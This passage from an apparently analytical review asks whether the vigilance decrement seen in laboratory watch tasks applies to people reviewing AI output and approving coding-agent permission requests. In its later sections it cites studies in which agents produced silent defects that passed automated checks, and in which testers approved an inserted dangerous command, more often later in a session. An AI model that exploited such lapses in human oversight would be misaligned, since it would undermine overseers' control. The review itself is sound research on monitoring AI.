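*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested a situation closer to overseeing a reliable machine. Participants worked with a flight simulator for 30 minutes, and the automation failed only once. One group had to steer, manage fuel and monitor the engines. Another only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual watch instead. In the three-task and visual-watch groups, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Those who only monitored the engines did equally well at both times.

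This result is encouraging for a reviewer who can concentrate on one demanding job, but less so for one who reviews code between messages and meetings. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had also found that people detected automation failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. People with other duties did worse, apparently because they relied too much on the automation. But an experiment with one failure per session collects only one yes or no from each person, so it can easily miss a moderate decline. If 16 of 20 people detect an early failure and 13 of another 20 detect a late one, the hit rate drops from 80 to 65 percent, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

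### Pairs of digits

In complex displays the signal is still something that changes on a screen. Symbolic tasks test premise 2 more directly because the observer has to judge what the symbols represent. In 1984 Warm, Dember, Lysaght and their colleagues reported that making such a judgement harder could prevent or even reverse the decline.

Participants watched pairs of digits. Under a simple rule, a pair was a signal if its digits differed by no more than one, such as 8 and 9. People detected fewer of these signals as the watch went on. A more complex rule also required the digits to sum to between 4 and 14, so 3 and 4 counted as a signal but 8 and 9 did not. Under this rule, people detected more signals over time, which the researchers called a vigilance increment.

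Other researchers could not reproduce the improvement. Premise 2 would be seriously weakened if harder thinking reliably had this effect. In 1987 Loeb, Noonan, Ash and Holding described several failed attempts and added three experiments of their own. In the first, which used six levels of complexity and sounds as cues, performance declined slightly overall. The second returned to the original simple and complex rules, again with cues, and gave similar results. The third had no cues, and people became slightly faster on the most complex task.

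Loeb and his colleagues suggested that the conflicting results came from details of the tasks, the cue sounds, and possibly differences between men and women. They thought some versions of the task did produce an improvement. *Vigilance and Target Detection* presents their work as evidence that extra mental demand helps only while it is low, and that the decline returns at higher levels. That reading is rather pessimistic, because Loeb and his colleagues also concluded that all the symbolic versions were fairly resistant to decline. See and her colleagues later found in their meta-analysis that the improvement may occur only under very particular conditions.

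Results since then have been just as mixed. Gyles and colleagues cite several studies in which people's performance declined little or not at all, and others in which it declined a lot. In a 2019 experiment by Claypoole and others, people again looked for pairs of digits that differed by no more than one, and the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. No more than 2 percent of the pairs were signals. In the 1984 experiments, up to 10 percent of the pairs were signals, and hit rates in several versions fell by 10 points or more between the first and second 20 minutes. Rarer signals may account for some of the difference, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

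Some supposedly symbolic tasks may have tested eyesight. Mouloua and Parasuraman asked people to spot lowercase letters among capitals. Performance fell more steeply over time when other letters surrounded the target letters, or when the targets appeared away from the centre of vision, where letters are harder to make out. In another experiment, researchers covered digits with visual noise. A decline on such tasks doesn't show that people get worse at thinking about symbols, because they may just have had more trouble reading them.

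Tasks that depend on word meaning avoid some of this difficulty. In the experiment with animal names, described above, participants had to know what the words meant to pick out the four-legged animals, and they still became less willing to report them over time. So the shift towards caution does not require a judgement about brightness or length, although recognising that a horse has four legs takes an adult very little thought.

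Practice may matter more than whether a task is sensory or symbolic. In 1981 Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could recognise certain signals with hardly any effort. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, these people performed steadily throughout a watch, and performance declined only on tasks that still required deliberate effort. An experienced programmer may notice some common slips just as easily. It is hard to see how anyone could practise recognising a wrong assumption that takes a new form in every project. If Fisk and Schneider were right, reviewers would get worse at catching such errors, which matter most, as a review goes on.

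### A watch over network traffic

Security analysts who inspect network traffic read symbols that software has already sorted through. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) simulated this work with 24 volunteers at a US Air Force base. The screen showed two columns of network addresses, each with a port number, which identifies a channel of communication. New entries appeared at the top 8 or 16 times a minute and pushed the older ones down. The signal was a new entry whose address and port both matched an entry already in its column. Participants had three seconds to report it.

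For 30 minutes they detected about 80 percent of signals. In the last ten minutes they detected 69 percent. Sawyer and colleagues concluded that their task was closely related to traditional vigilance tasks, and suggested shifts of 30 minutes. The results look less uniform when separated by condition, each of which had only six participants:

| New entries per minute | Share that were signals | Signals per person in ten minutes | Hit rate in each ten-minute period |
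|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 4 | 88%, 96%, 96%, 75% |
| 8 | 20% | 16 | 96%, 92%, 89%, 80% |
| 16 | 5% | 8 | 60%, 60%, 58%, 44% |
| 16 | 20% | 32 | 77%, 78%, 77%, 78% |

In the first row, six people saw four signals each, so the drop from 96 to 75 percent means that they went from catching 23 of 24 signals to catching 18. The people in the last row saw the most signals, and their performance did not decline. The analysis did not establish that the decline differed between conditions, and with groups this small it was very unlikely to.

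The group with fast entries and rare signals had the lowest hit rates. Even the fast rate, 16 entries a minute, is slow by the usual standards of vigilance research. Sawyer and colleagues chose it because people in a pilot study could not do the task properly at 24. Comparing strings of twelve digits takes time, which is a reason to be careful about applying "fast" or "slow" labels from studies of flashing lights to any kind of reading. A reviewer who has to approve a dozen simple commands a minute may be under more time pressure than someone watching 30 flashes a minute.

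Participants reported false signals less than 1 percent of the time, too rarely to show whether they had lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion.

### Averaging columns of numbers

Gyles and colleagues wanted a symbolic task that would reveal which of these had changed. Each item was a column of four three-digit numbers, shown for 1.5 seconds. Participants imagined that the numbers measured activity on four computer servers, and pressed a key if they thought the servers were under attack. Readings averaged 490 normally and 510 during an attack, with a standard deviation of 20 in both cases.

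A single number was poor evidence because the two ranges overlapped. With a standard deviation of 20, someone who relied on one number could reach a sensitivity (d′) of at most (510 − 490)/20 = 1. The average of four numbers has a standard deviation of only 10, so a person who averaged perfectly could reach a d′ of 2. The digits were easy to read, and the evidence for an attack came in degrees, as signal detection theory requires.

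The researchers recruited 200 people online and analysed the results of 180. Each person viewed 40 columns a minute for 12 minutes, and one column in five came from an attack. Between the first four minutes and the last four, the hit rate fell by one percentage point and the false alarm rate by slightly less. Both changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The average response time was 819 milliseconds in the first four minutes and 816 in the last four.

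There were some small changes beneath these steady results. The researchers fitted a model in which a person either estimates the average and compares it with a cutoff, or has a lapse of attention and guesses. Between the first and last thirds of the session, lapses rose from about 5 to 7 percent of items, and people who lapsed became less likely to guess "attack". Their estimates also became slightly more accurate. The typical error fell from 8.7 to 8.0, which would raise d′ on attended items from about 1.51 to 1.57. Each of these effects changed the hit rate by only about one percentage point, and they partly cancelled out. The cutoff did not change. When the researchers compared the two halves of the session instead, lapses had still increased, but the evidence for better estimates was no longer convincing.

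This is probably the best evidence against a broad version of premise 2. The same laboratory had found a clear decline in an earlier online experiment that used a sensory task and the same share of signals. Replacing shapes with numbers seems to have removed nearly all of that decline.

The instructions told participants that normal activity averaged below 500 and attacks above it. Gyles and colleagues suggest that the numbers may have helped because people could remember this figure, whereas someone judging brightness has to keep a vaguer standard in mind. Most reviewers have no such figure when deciding, for example, whether a modelling assumption is doubtful enough to mention. Written acceptance criteria might serve a similar purpose for some errors, such as a missing permission check, and would be worth testing.

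The analysis may also have missed some of the decline. Gyles and colleagues excluded 20 people whose d′ fell below 0.25 in any third of the session, in order to remove participants who had misunderstood the task. This would also have removed anyone who began well but stopped paying attention near the end. The session was also short and had far more signals than a reviewer of good AI output would expect. Gyles and colleagues say that longer watches and other signal rates need testing.

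### Do laboratory watches represent real work?

Several researchers have doubted whether we can learn much about work from laboratory watches at all. Thackray and colleagues cite Kibler (1965) and Smith and Lucaccini (1969), who argued that monitoring modern equipment usually involves clear and lasting signals, several places to look, and complicated decisions, so nobody could assume that performance would decline as it did on simple watches. Robert Mackie, one of the researchers who ran the sonar experiment in the last section, was another long-standing critic.

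More radically, Peter Hancock suggested in 2013 that experimenters create the decrement by making people watch displays they would never choose to watch. The title of his article refers to "iatrogenically created psychological phenomena", by analogy with illnesses caused by medical treatment. If he is right, a mathematician who wants to know whether a proof is correct is in a different position from Mackworth's observers, even if both sit still for two hours.

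*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) reports two experiments in which a total of 123 people detected targets while doing a tracking task in a driving simulator. Performance declined at different points on different measures. Rann and Almor caution that results from standard attention tests may not fully carry over to jobs in which people coordinate several tasks for long periods.

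Defenders of the laboratory findings can point to declines in more realistic settings. The field began with a problem the Royal Air Force noticed among trained observers on patrol. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a 1989 study in which soldiers stood in a foxhole for three hours of simulated sentry duty and fired a rifle simulator at silhouettes of enemy troops. They took longer to detect the silhouettes as time went on, and the researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. Later studies reported declines during semi-automated train operation and industrial process control. Hancock himself co-authored the network traffic study, which found a decline in people who believed they were doing important work for the Air Force.

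These replies are good evidence that the decline also occurs outside dull laboratory tasks. They are weaker evidence about reviewing AI output, because a realistic job can still have a simple signal. A soldier in a foxhole watches for a shape, just as Mackworth's observers watched for a movement. The critics have shown that complex work sometimes produces little decline, but not that skilled people are immune to it. Elliott's simulations and Adams's experiments are reasons to measure the decline in each new kind of work before designing shifts around it.

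### From a digit to an assumption

Premise 2 is defensible only in a narrow form. People can slow down or report signals less often even when the signals are clear, lasting and symbolic, so a decline does not require faint or brief signals. But the results for symbolic tasks range from a large loss to a slight gain, and none of the tasks required finding a conceptual error.

Vigilance researchers often call symbolic tasks "cognitive", which makes them sound more like review than they are. The label covers both refuting a proof and deciding whether a digit is even, which takes only simple arithmetic.

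Experimenters choose such small judgements for practical reasons. To see how performance changes over time, they need many similar items with definite answers. Gyles and colleagues could show each participant 480 columns of numbers in 12 minutes and count the hits in each third of the session. A long proof with one gap would give a single hit or miss per person, and the next proof might be easier or harder. Participants also have to learn the task in a few minutes, which rules out anything that takes years of training.

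In the digit tasks, participants know exactly what a signal looks like before the watch begins. Everything they need is on the screen, apart from a one-sentence rule. The biologists who reviewed the agent's analysis of fruit flies had no rule to look for a single fly used to represent the group. They had to understand what the analysis was supposed to measure and recognise that the procedure did not measure it. Other conceptual errors are omissions, such as a case nobody handled, and the reviewer has to think of the case before noticing that it is missing.

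Items in a digit watch are also independent, so seeing one pair of digits does not help anyone judge a later pair. A reviewer's understanding of a large program, however, builds up, so the second half hour may be more productive than the first, even if the reviewer is getting tired. Rann and Almor point out that learning can hide or delay a decline in demanding tasks. The same problem would affect any attempt to measure how reviewers change over a session, unless the experimenters vary the order of the material.

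A lapse can also do more harm when the parts depend on each other. A mathematician who overlooks a condition on page two of a proof may accept a false step on page nine despite paying full attention to it, whereas missing one column of numbers doesn't affect how an observer judges the next.

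## Proposed causes and what they predict for absorbing work

None of the vigilance tasks described so far required anyone to find a conceptual error, so a prediction about reviewers depends on what causes the decline in performance, which psychologists disagree about. If attention is depleted by use, an expert who concentrates hard on a proof should decline at least as much as someone watching a clock, whereas if boredom is the cause, the expert may not decline at all. The cause bears on whether reviewing shares the conditions that matter (premise 3) and whether engagement can cancel the effect (premise 4).

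### Depletion of attention

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman, Gerald Matthews, William Helton and other psychologists explain the decline by depletion. They propose that telling signals from non-signals uses up mental resources, and that an observer on watch, who has to judge one event after another, uses them up faster than they recover. The observer then processes later events less fully, and so misses more signals or takes longer to respond. On this account, a harder task should deplete the resources faster, and rest should restore them.

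The theory's weak point is its concept of "resources". Critics have long complained that the theory is circular, because the fall in performance is often the only sign that resources have run out. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) describes the theory as qualitative and vague at best. Some researchers have looked for a physical resource. One proposal is that active brain cells run short of glucose and can draw on a reserve in neighbouring cells when a task seems worth it, but *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* finds too little evidence that this causes the decline. Blood flow in the brain also falls along with performance, but it might fall just because people are trying less.

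Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, made the theory easier to test by assuming that the resources include working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. They also assumed that remembering positions draws on a partly different supply from remembering letters. If both are true, how much people recover during a break should depend on what they do in it.

They asked 521 students to watch small ovals that appeared every 1.2 seconds beside a central cross, and to press a key when an oval was 25 millimetres from the cross instead of 20. After three and a half minutes, each student spent just under two minutes on one of five activities and then returned to the task. The table compares performance just before and just after this interruption. A′, the substitute for d′ described earlier, measures sensitivity.

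| Activity during the interruption | Change in A′ | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest, with a countdown | +0.053 | −12 ms |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 | +4 ms |
| Watching for the letter O | +0.004 | +25 ms |
| Remembering the positions of dots | −0.011 | +18 ms |
| Continuing the same watch | −0.043 | +41 ms |

Resource theory predicted that people would do best after a rest and worst after continuing the watch, with letter memory the best of the other three conditions because it overlaps least with the watch. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders fit this prediction, and both measures produced one of them. Helton and Russell put the probability of such a match by chance at 0.017, but this overstates the evidence because rival theories can also explain the best and worst places. With those two places fixed, resource theory allows two of the six remaining orders, so the chance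 of a match is one in three. A′ can also fall when people only become more cautious.

The number-averaging experiment by Gyles and colleagues is harder for resource theory to explain, because participants' estimates became, if anything, more accurate. The experiment lasted 12 minutes, which was long enough for depletion, since the performance of Helton and Russell's students had declined within four. Resource theorists also expect a loss of sensitivity, but the newer analyses mostly found more caution and more lapses.

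If the theory is right, being absorbed in the work does not protect a reviewer from the decline in vigilance. Checking a proof keeps working memory full, so the decline should be at least as large as on a simple monitoring task, and larger for harder proofs. A break spent reading other code would restore less than a walk. However, reviewers set their own pace, so under the theory they may recover during short pauses that a monitoring task does not allow.

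### Boredom and mindless routine

Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and their colleagues argued for the opposite cause, too little demand. Keeping watch gives the observer little to do except repeat the same uneventful judgement. The observer stops attending and begins to respond by routine, even when a signal finally appears. Psychologists call this an underload theory.

Robertson's group designed the Sustained Attention to Response Task to encourage this state. People press a key for every ordinary item and must hold back when the rare signal appears. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about absent-mindedness did worse on the task. But in a 1994 study by Grubb and others, absent-minded people did as well as others on a traditional vigilance task, though they rated it as more demanding.

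Grier, Warm and colleagues reasoned in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003) that a mindless task should feel easy. They had 64 students act as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Pictures of a part appeared 20 times a minute for a fifth of a second each, and one in twenty showed a damaged part, marked by a dot out of place. Half the students pressed a key for damaged parts, as in a traditional vigilance task. The others pressed for good parts and held back for damaged ones, as in Robertson's task.

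Sixteen students from each group rated their workload afterwards on a standard scale from 0 to 100. The two groups' averages were almost identical and near the upper end, far above the ratings from students who had sorted playing cards. The remaining students answered questions about stress. Both groups ended the watch more distressed than a reference sample and had more intrusive thoughts about how well they were doing. Hits fell over time in both groups. They fell less among those who pressed for good parts, even though that version was supposed to make people more mindless.

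The workload ratings are the best evidence against the idea that observers simply stop paying attention. The comparison of hits is less convincing because, in the version modelled on Robertson's task, a student who daydreamed and pressed nothing was credited with a detection if the part happened to be damaged. Students in this version failed to press for about 16 percent of good parts, while the traditional group wrongly rejected only 3 percent. High workload ratings also don't show that mental resources ran out, because forcing oneself to attend to something dull is hard work too. Both groups finished less engaged than the reference sample, as underload theory predicts.

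Other results support the underload explanation. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites a study in which people performed worse on an undemanding task alone than when they also had a second task, and several in which making the task more varied or engaging improved performance. Mackworth's telephone call also supports it, because the call helped observers without giving them much rest. However, in the flight simulator experiment described above, people with extra duties were the ones who got worse at catching the failure.

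The underload explanation predicts little or no decline for an expert absorbed in a hard review. The risk would be in the dull stretches, such as the twentieth file in which an agent has renamed the same variable.

Both theories could be partly right if people do best at a moderate level of demand. One recent study found a marked decline under low and high mental load but none under moderate load, though later studies have not always replicated the result. This compromise is plausible, but it fits almost any outcome unless someone can say beforehand whether a particular review is a moderate load or a heavy one.

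### Attention that drifts to other thoughts

David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek concluded that neither monotony nor depletion explained all the evidence. In *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015), they proposed that the supply of attention stays constant but people gradually lose control over where it goes. The mind wanders by default, and keeping it on a task takes deliberate control. As that control weakens with time on task, more attention goes to unrelated thoughts, and people miss signals once the task gets less than it needs.

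Suppose a person has 100 units of attention, an easy watch needs 40 and a hard review needs 80. If 30 units drift away after half an hour, the remaining 70 are enough for the watch but not for the review. For the same reason, people can let their minds wander more during easy tasks with little harm to their performance, as Seli (2018) explains. A harder review therefore leaves less attention free to wander, but any attention that does wander harms the reviewer's performance more.

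*Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025) reports on 310 students who did a ten-minute online version of Robertson's task, pressing a key for every digit except 3. At 15 interruptions, they rated where their attention had been, from 1 (completely on the task) to 5 (completely off it). Between the first and last thirds of the task, the average rating rose from about 1.4 to 1.8, while accuracy, measured by A′, fell from about 0.82 to 0.77. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy (the two changes had a correlation of 0.48).

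This is good evidence that mind-wandering and missed signals increase together, but it cannot show whether one causes the other or something else causes both. The evidence for a loss of control is weaker. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites one study in which control did not weaken with time on task, and another in which its decline was only slightly related to the decline in detection.

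Schwartzman and colleagues also asked students how interesting, motivating and difficult the task had been. Students who gave higher ratings on any of the three showed a smaller rise in mind wandering. Those who found the task more interesting or motivating also had steadier response times, but their loss of accuracy was not reliably smaller. Rating the task five points more interesting on the nine-point scale was associated with an estimated loss of accuracy about two-thirds smaller than average, but the estimate was so imprecise that there may be no benefit at all. The students gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have called the task dull because they had done badly.

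People can have similar lapses while reading. Most have reached the bottom of a page and realised that they took none of it in. A reader who notices the lapse can go back, whereas someone watching a clock cannot recover a signal missed in this way. Researchers can detect unnoticed lapses by giving people a text that stops making sense partway through and seeing how far they read on. The words can all still be ordinary, so only a reader who is following the meaning will notice the problem.

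Conceptual errors are similar, since each line of a faulty proof may look normal. But a reviewer who misses a subtle wrong assumption could have been paying full attention. To detect lapses in a code review, experimenters would need to seed errors that anyone following the code would question, such as a function that returns before doing its work. If reviewers missed more of these as the session went on, drifting attention would be a likely reason.

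### Effort that moves to something more rewarding

Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that people withdraw effort from a task because they have better uses for it. Attention and working memory can handle only a few tasks at once, so staying with one task means giving up others. People weigh the benefit of continuing against the value of the alternatives, often unconsciously. After many uneventful minutes, continuing seems less worthwhile, and they shift their effort to planning the evening or checking messages. Because no mental resource has run out in this account, people should recover as soon as the task becomes worth the effort again.

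The benefit of careful reading can change in the same way for a reviewer. Suppose a programmer who reads carefully gets through 12 pages an hour and catches 70 percent of errors. If one page in ten contains an error, careful reading finds about 0.84 errors an hour. If one page in a hundred does, it finds about one error every 12 hours. A programmer with other work waiting may sensibly begin to skim. *Attention when you need* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which attention takes effort, so what looks like a lapse can be the best trade-off between performance and effort.

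Experiments with rewards give the theory some support. People on a watch do better when they can earn something, but the improvement is brief, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. A simple version of the theory predicts that it would last as long as the reward. In *Computational underpinnings of cognitive effortful performance in short timescales*, about 200 people in four experiments gave fewer correct responses per second as they continued, in both short and long blocks of trials. The paper attributes this to people allocating less to the task. That fits a change of priorities, but people might also allocate less because they have less to give.

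Helton and Russell's results are the best reason to doubt that motivation is the whole explanation. Remembering letters and remembering dots both gave students something new to do, but students did better on the vigilance task when they returned to it after the letters. A theory based on the value of each activity does not obviously predict this. However, the difference was small, and the two memory tasks may not have been equally hard.

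The prediction for an expert depends on how interested they are, what is at stake and what else they could be doing. A mathematician who badly wants to know whether a theorem is true should stay attentive, while a contractor paid per review should become less attentive over time. High stakes may partly explain why a study of mammogram reading, cited in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, found no fall in sensitivity over time, but those readers also differed from laboratory volunteers in other ways, including their training.

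### Computational models of lapses and caution

Computational modellers have tried to replace loose talk of resources with quantities that they can estimate. In the model that Gyles and colleagues fitted to their number-averaging task, the hit rate is

H = (1 − L) × A + L × G,

where L is the share of items that fall in a lapse, A is the hit rate while attentive, and G is the chance that a person in a lapse happens to report a signal.

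For a reviewer, G is close to zero, because a reviewer who has not taken in a page cannot write a useful objection to it. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of errors while attentive and lapses on 5 percent of pages has an overall hit rate of 66.5 percent. If lapses rise to 20 percent of pages, the overall rate falls to 56 percent. If the reviewer also becomes more cautious about flagging errors, so that the attentive hit rate drops to 60 percent, the overall rate falls to 48 percent.

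*Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* applied a model of this type to a sensory vigilance task. Participants judged whether the position of a mark came from a narrow or a wide range, and their hit rate clearly fell with time on task. In the fitted model, the fall came from greater caution, more lapses and a change in how people guessed. In the number-averaging task, however, the increase in lapses hardly affected hits.

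These models describe what changes but not why. A lapse could come from exhaustion, boredom, mind wandering or a decision to think about something else, so the models make no fixed prediction for an absorbed expert. They suggest, however, that any decline would consist mainly of lapses and greater caution. A lapse would do less damage if the reviewer noticed it and reread the page.

### Can understanding an argument become automatic?

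Whatever causes the vigilance decrement, practice might protect experts from it, as it did the trained observers in Fisk and Schneider's 1981 study. Fisk and Schneider explained this result with a theory that Schneider and Shiffrin (1977) had developed from visual search experiments. The theory distinguishes controlled processing, which is slow and deliberate and occupies working memory, from automatic processing, which is fast and takes little effort. Automatic processing develops only after long practice in which the same thing always calls for the same response. Fisk and Schneider attributed the vigilance decrement to controlled processing.

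Much of an expert's reading is automatic in this sense. A beginner may have to puzzle over each symbol in an integral, while a mathematician takes in the whole expression and can think about what it means. Experienced programmers may also spot an unclosed file or a misspelt variable automatically.

Judging an argument does not meet the condition for automatic processing, because the same line can require different responses. For example, exchanging a limit and an integral is correct in some proofs and a mistake in others, depending on the assumptions about the functions. Practice can make a mathematician automatically notice that this step needs justification, but checking whether the assumptions justify it still takes deliberate thought, however many proofs the mathematician has read.

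Expertise can still help without making the judgement automatic. Schneider and Shiffrin found that people searched better in the deliberate mode after learning to group the items into categories. A reviewer who knows the usual kinds of error has fewer possibilities to consider. But Schneider and Shiffrin also found that automatic responses can interrupt deliberate processing. Automatically noticing spelling and formatting slips could therefore distract a reviewer from the argument during a hard review.

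Existing experiments do not rule out any of these accounts as a partial cause. Only the depletion account predicts that absorption gives an expert no protection, and its best evidence comes from students watching ovals for a few minutes. An absorbed expert's performance therefore probably declines less than performance on Mackworth's clock, but the evidence is not enough to accept the opposite of premise 4, that engagement removes the decline altogether.

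| Account | Decline expected in an expert absorbed in a hard review | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Depletion | At least as large as on a simple watch | Rest, or work that uses different abilities |
| Underload | Little or none until the work becomes routine | More variety or demand |
| Resource control | Less wandering, but a higher cost when it happens | Interest, and anything that brings attention back to the task |
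| Opportunity cost | Small if interest and stakes are high, larger if other activities look better | Rewards for finding errors, fewer distractions |
| Computational models | No fixed size; mainly lapses and caution | Depends on which of these has grown |
| Automatic detection | None for well-practised slips, some for conceptual errors | Practice, where errors keep the same form |

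## How far reviewing AI output resembles a watch

Premise 3 is that reviewing AI output shares the conditions that matter for the vigilance decrement. The experiments suggest that these may include a pace set by somebody else, brief signals, a load on memory, fast events, rare signals, and a long session without a break. A mathematician reading a proof faces few of these conditions, while a programmer answering an agent's permission requests faces more.

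### Pace, persistence and memory

Unlike Mackworth's observers, a reviewer can slow down for a difficult passage, but this freedom has limits when work piles up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviews with 24 others. Of those surveyed, 41 percent said that they felt pressure to review faster at least half the time. Since AI tools began writing code, 42 percent had felt this pressure more often and 13 percent less often. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69 percent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce.

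But this pressure acts over hours and days. A programmer with six changes waiting can still spend ten minutes on one function and leave less time for the others. The pressure probably shortens the review, but it doesn't require the programmer to judge an item every two seconds.

Errors in finished work also stay in view, like the signals that Thackray's students almost never missed. But anyone who looked at those signals would have recognised them, whereas a reviewer can look at a wrong assumption for an hour and still miss the error because they never question it.

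Reviewers also decide when to stop looking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairs, so the difference doesn't show how much longer they searched. Nothing on the screen disappeared, so those who missed a defect could have kept looking.

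People who supervise an agent while it runs have less opportunity to go back over what it has done. Mitchell and colleagues note that the details of a run are spread across components that can change or disappear.

Review most resembles a demanding watch in its load on memory, but Parasuraman's observers lost sensitivity when that load was combined with fast events, which reviewers rarely face. AI assistance may add to the load. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of how programmers understand code, found that AI assistance increased their workload regardless of code size or experience. The proposed reason is that programmers had to follow the code and also compare the AI's output with their own understanding of it. Many reviewers may now do both, since among those Newman and colleagues asked about using AI in reviews, 79 percent used it to understand changes.

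Long, unbroken sessions may be less common in review than in the laboratory. The median respondent in the same survey reviewed for 6 to 10 hours a week, or one to two hours per working day if spread evenly. But one interviewee said reviews could fill eight hours a day. Another reported more switching between tasks, which might serve as a break or add to the load, depending on which theory of vigilance is right. Fifty-six percent of respondents felt more mentally drained by reviewing than before, but the survey did not measure whether they caught fewer errors later in a session.

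### Counting events in a code change

Suppose a programmer spends 40 minutes on a change with 400 lines, 40 functions and 10 files, and one line contains an error. Both the event rate and the prevalence depend on what counts as an item:

| Item inspected | Items per minute | Share containing the error |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 10 | 0.25% |
| Function | 1 | 2.5% |
| File | 0.25 | 10% |
| Whole change | 0.025 | 100% |

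None of these units is clearly right. A missing permission check is not on any line, and a wrong assumption may affect five functions at once. The programmer will also read some lines several times and skip others. None of the rates in the table reaches the 24 events a minute that Parasuraman counted as fast, but they are a poor guide to how quickly the programmer must make judgements. Researchers therefore can't predict the decline in a long review by looking up its event rate in the laboratory literature.

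Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or modify a file, and these requests are easier to count. The programmer answers yes or no to each one. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that approving each request meant clicking something every ten seconds. That is six requests a minute, close to the slower rate in the network traffic experiment. Each request is a separate item, most are harmless, and a dangerous one may look much like the rest. However, the agent waits for an answer, so the programmer can take as long as necessary, though every delay holds up the work.

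Many people do not read all these requests closely. Of 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in the same study, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users approved 93 percent of permission requests, and later put the rate at 97 percent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, so they do object when there is more to disagree with.

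An experiment in the later article is more informative. A research company hired 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in the session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

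This result fits a vigilance decrement in AI oversight, but it has several possible explanations. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late groups were different people. Testers who click through requests quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner, in which case the late group would contain more careless people from the outset. Anthropic counted requests instead of minutes. It also reported no false alarm rate, so lower sensitivity cannot be distinguished from a stricter criterion. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it was introducing an automated check to replace most of these requests.

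Even taken at face value, the decline explains few of the misses. If testers had refused 17 percent of dangerous commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143 and still missed 874.

### Rare errors and fresh observers

People can miss rare targets without being tired. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect.

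The images stayed on the screen until people answered, so people missed rare targets even though they could take their time and the targets did not disappear. *Too Much of the Same* (2026), a paper on when AI systems should pass decisions to people, cites later work by Wolfe and Michael Van Wert that separated two effects of rare targets. People want more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up the search sooner. The paper also cites a 2013 study that found the prevalence effect in newly trained airport screeners.

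Giving up sooner is especially relevant to review because reviewers set their own pace. This should protect them from some problems of a watch, but it also lets them stop before they reach an error.

The effect extends beyond images. In 2018 Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock had people process 300 emails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1, 5 or 20 percent of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1 percent. Reading an email for signs of fraud is closer to reviewing AI output than looking for a tool in a suitcase is, though it takes much less understanding than checking a proof.

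Adding people does not necessarily help, because they can share a bias. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people labelled images. People missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced both kinds of error, but it increased misses when only 10 percent of images contained a target. In one experiment, individuals in that condition missed more than half the targets, so the majority often missed them too.

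If three reviewers each independently catch 45 percent of errors, a majority vote catches only 43 percent. Stopping the change when any one of them objects catches 83 percent, but causes more false alarms. A team that expects errors to be rare should be wary of letting two approvals overrule one objection.

People can also become stricter about what they accept when problems become rare. In a 2018 study by David Levari and colleagues, people judged whether research proposals were ethical. As unethical proposals became less common, people began to reject ambiguous ones they would have accepted earlier. A reviewer whose AI system keeps improving might similarly start to object to trivial flaws. This would not help much with a hidden wrong assumption, because the reviewer would first need some reason to suspect it. Still, the study gives a reason not to assume that rare errors always lead to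 approval.

### Reliance on a system that is usually right

A reviewer may also relax because of who or what produced the work. Automation researchers call it complacency when people monitor a reliable system too loosely, and automation bias when people accept even its wrong suggestions. Molloy and Parasuraman tested for complacency in a flight simulator, with only one failure per session. *Looks Fine to Me* followed people through several encounters with a fallible agent.

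Each participant did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent produced, in varying order, one correct solution, one that visibly failed the automated checks, and one that passed them but had a silent defect. Participants fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, even though their physiological arousal fell gradually over the session.

The improvement is the opposite of a vigilance decrement, but participants saw their results between the rounds and learned that passing the checks was not enough. That lesson could have hidden a decline. They did some extra checking on just over 90 percent of these tasks in both rounds, but in the second round more of their checks addressed the task's particular requirements, and they recognised the defect more often when they saw evidence of it.

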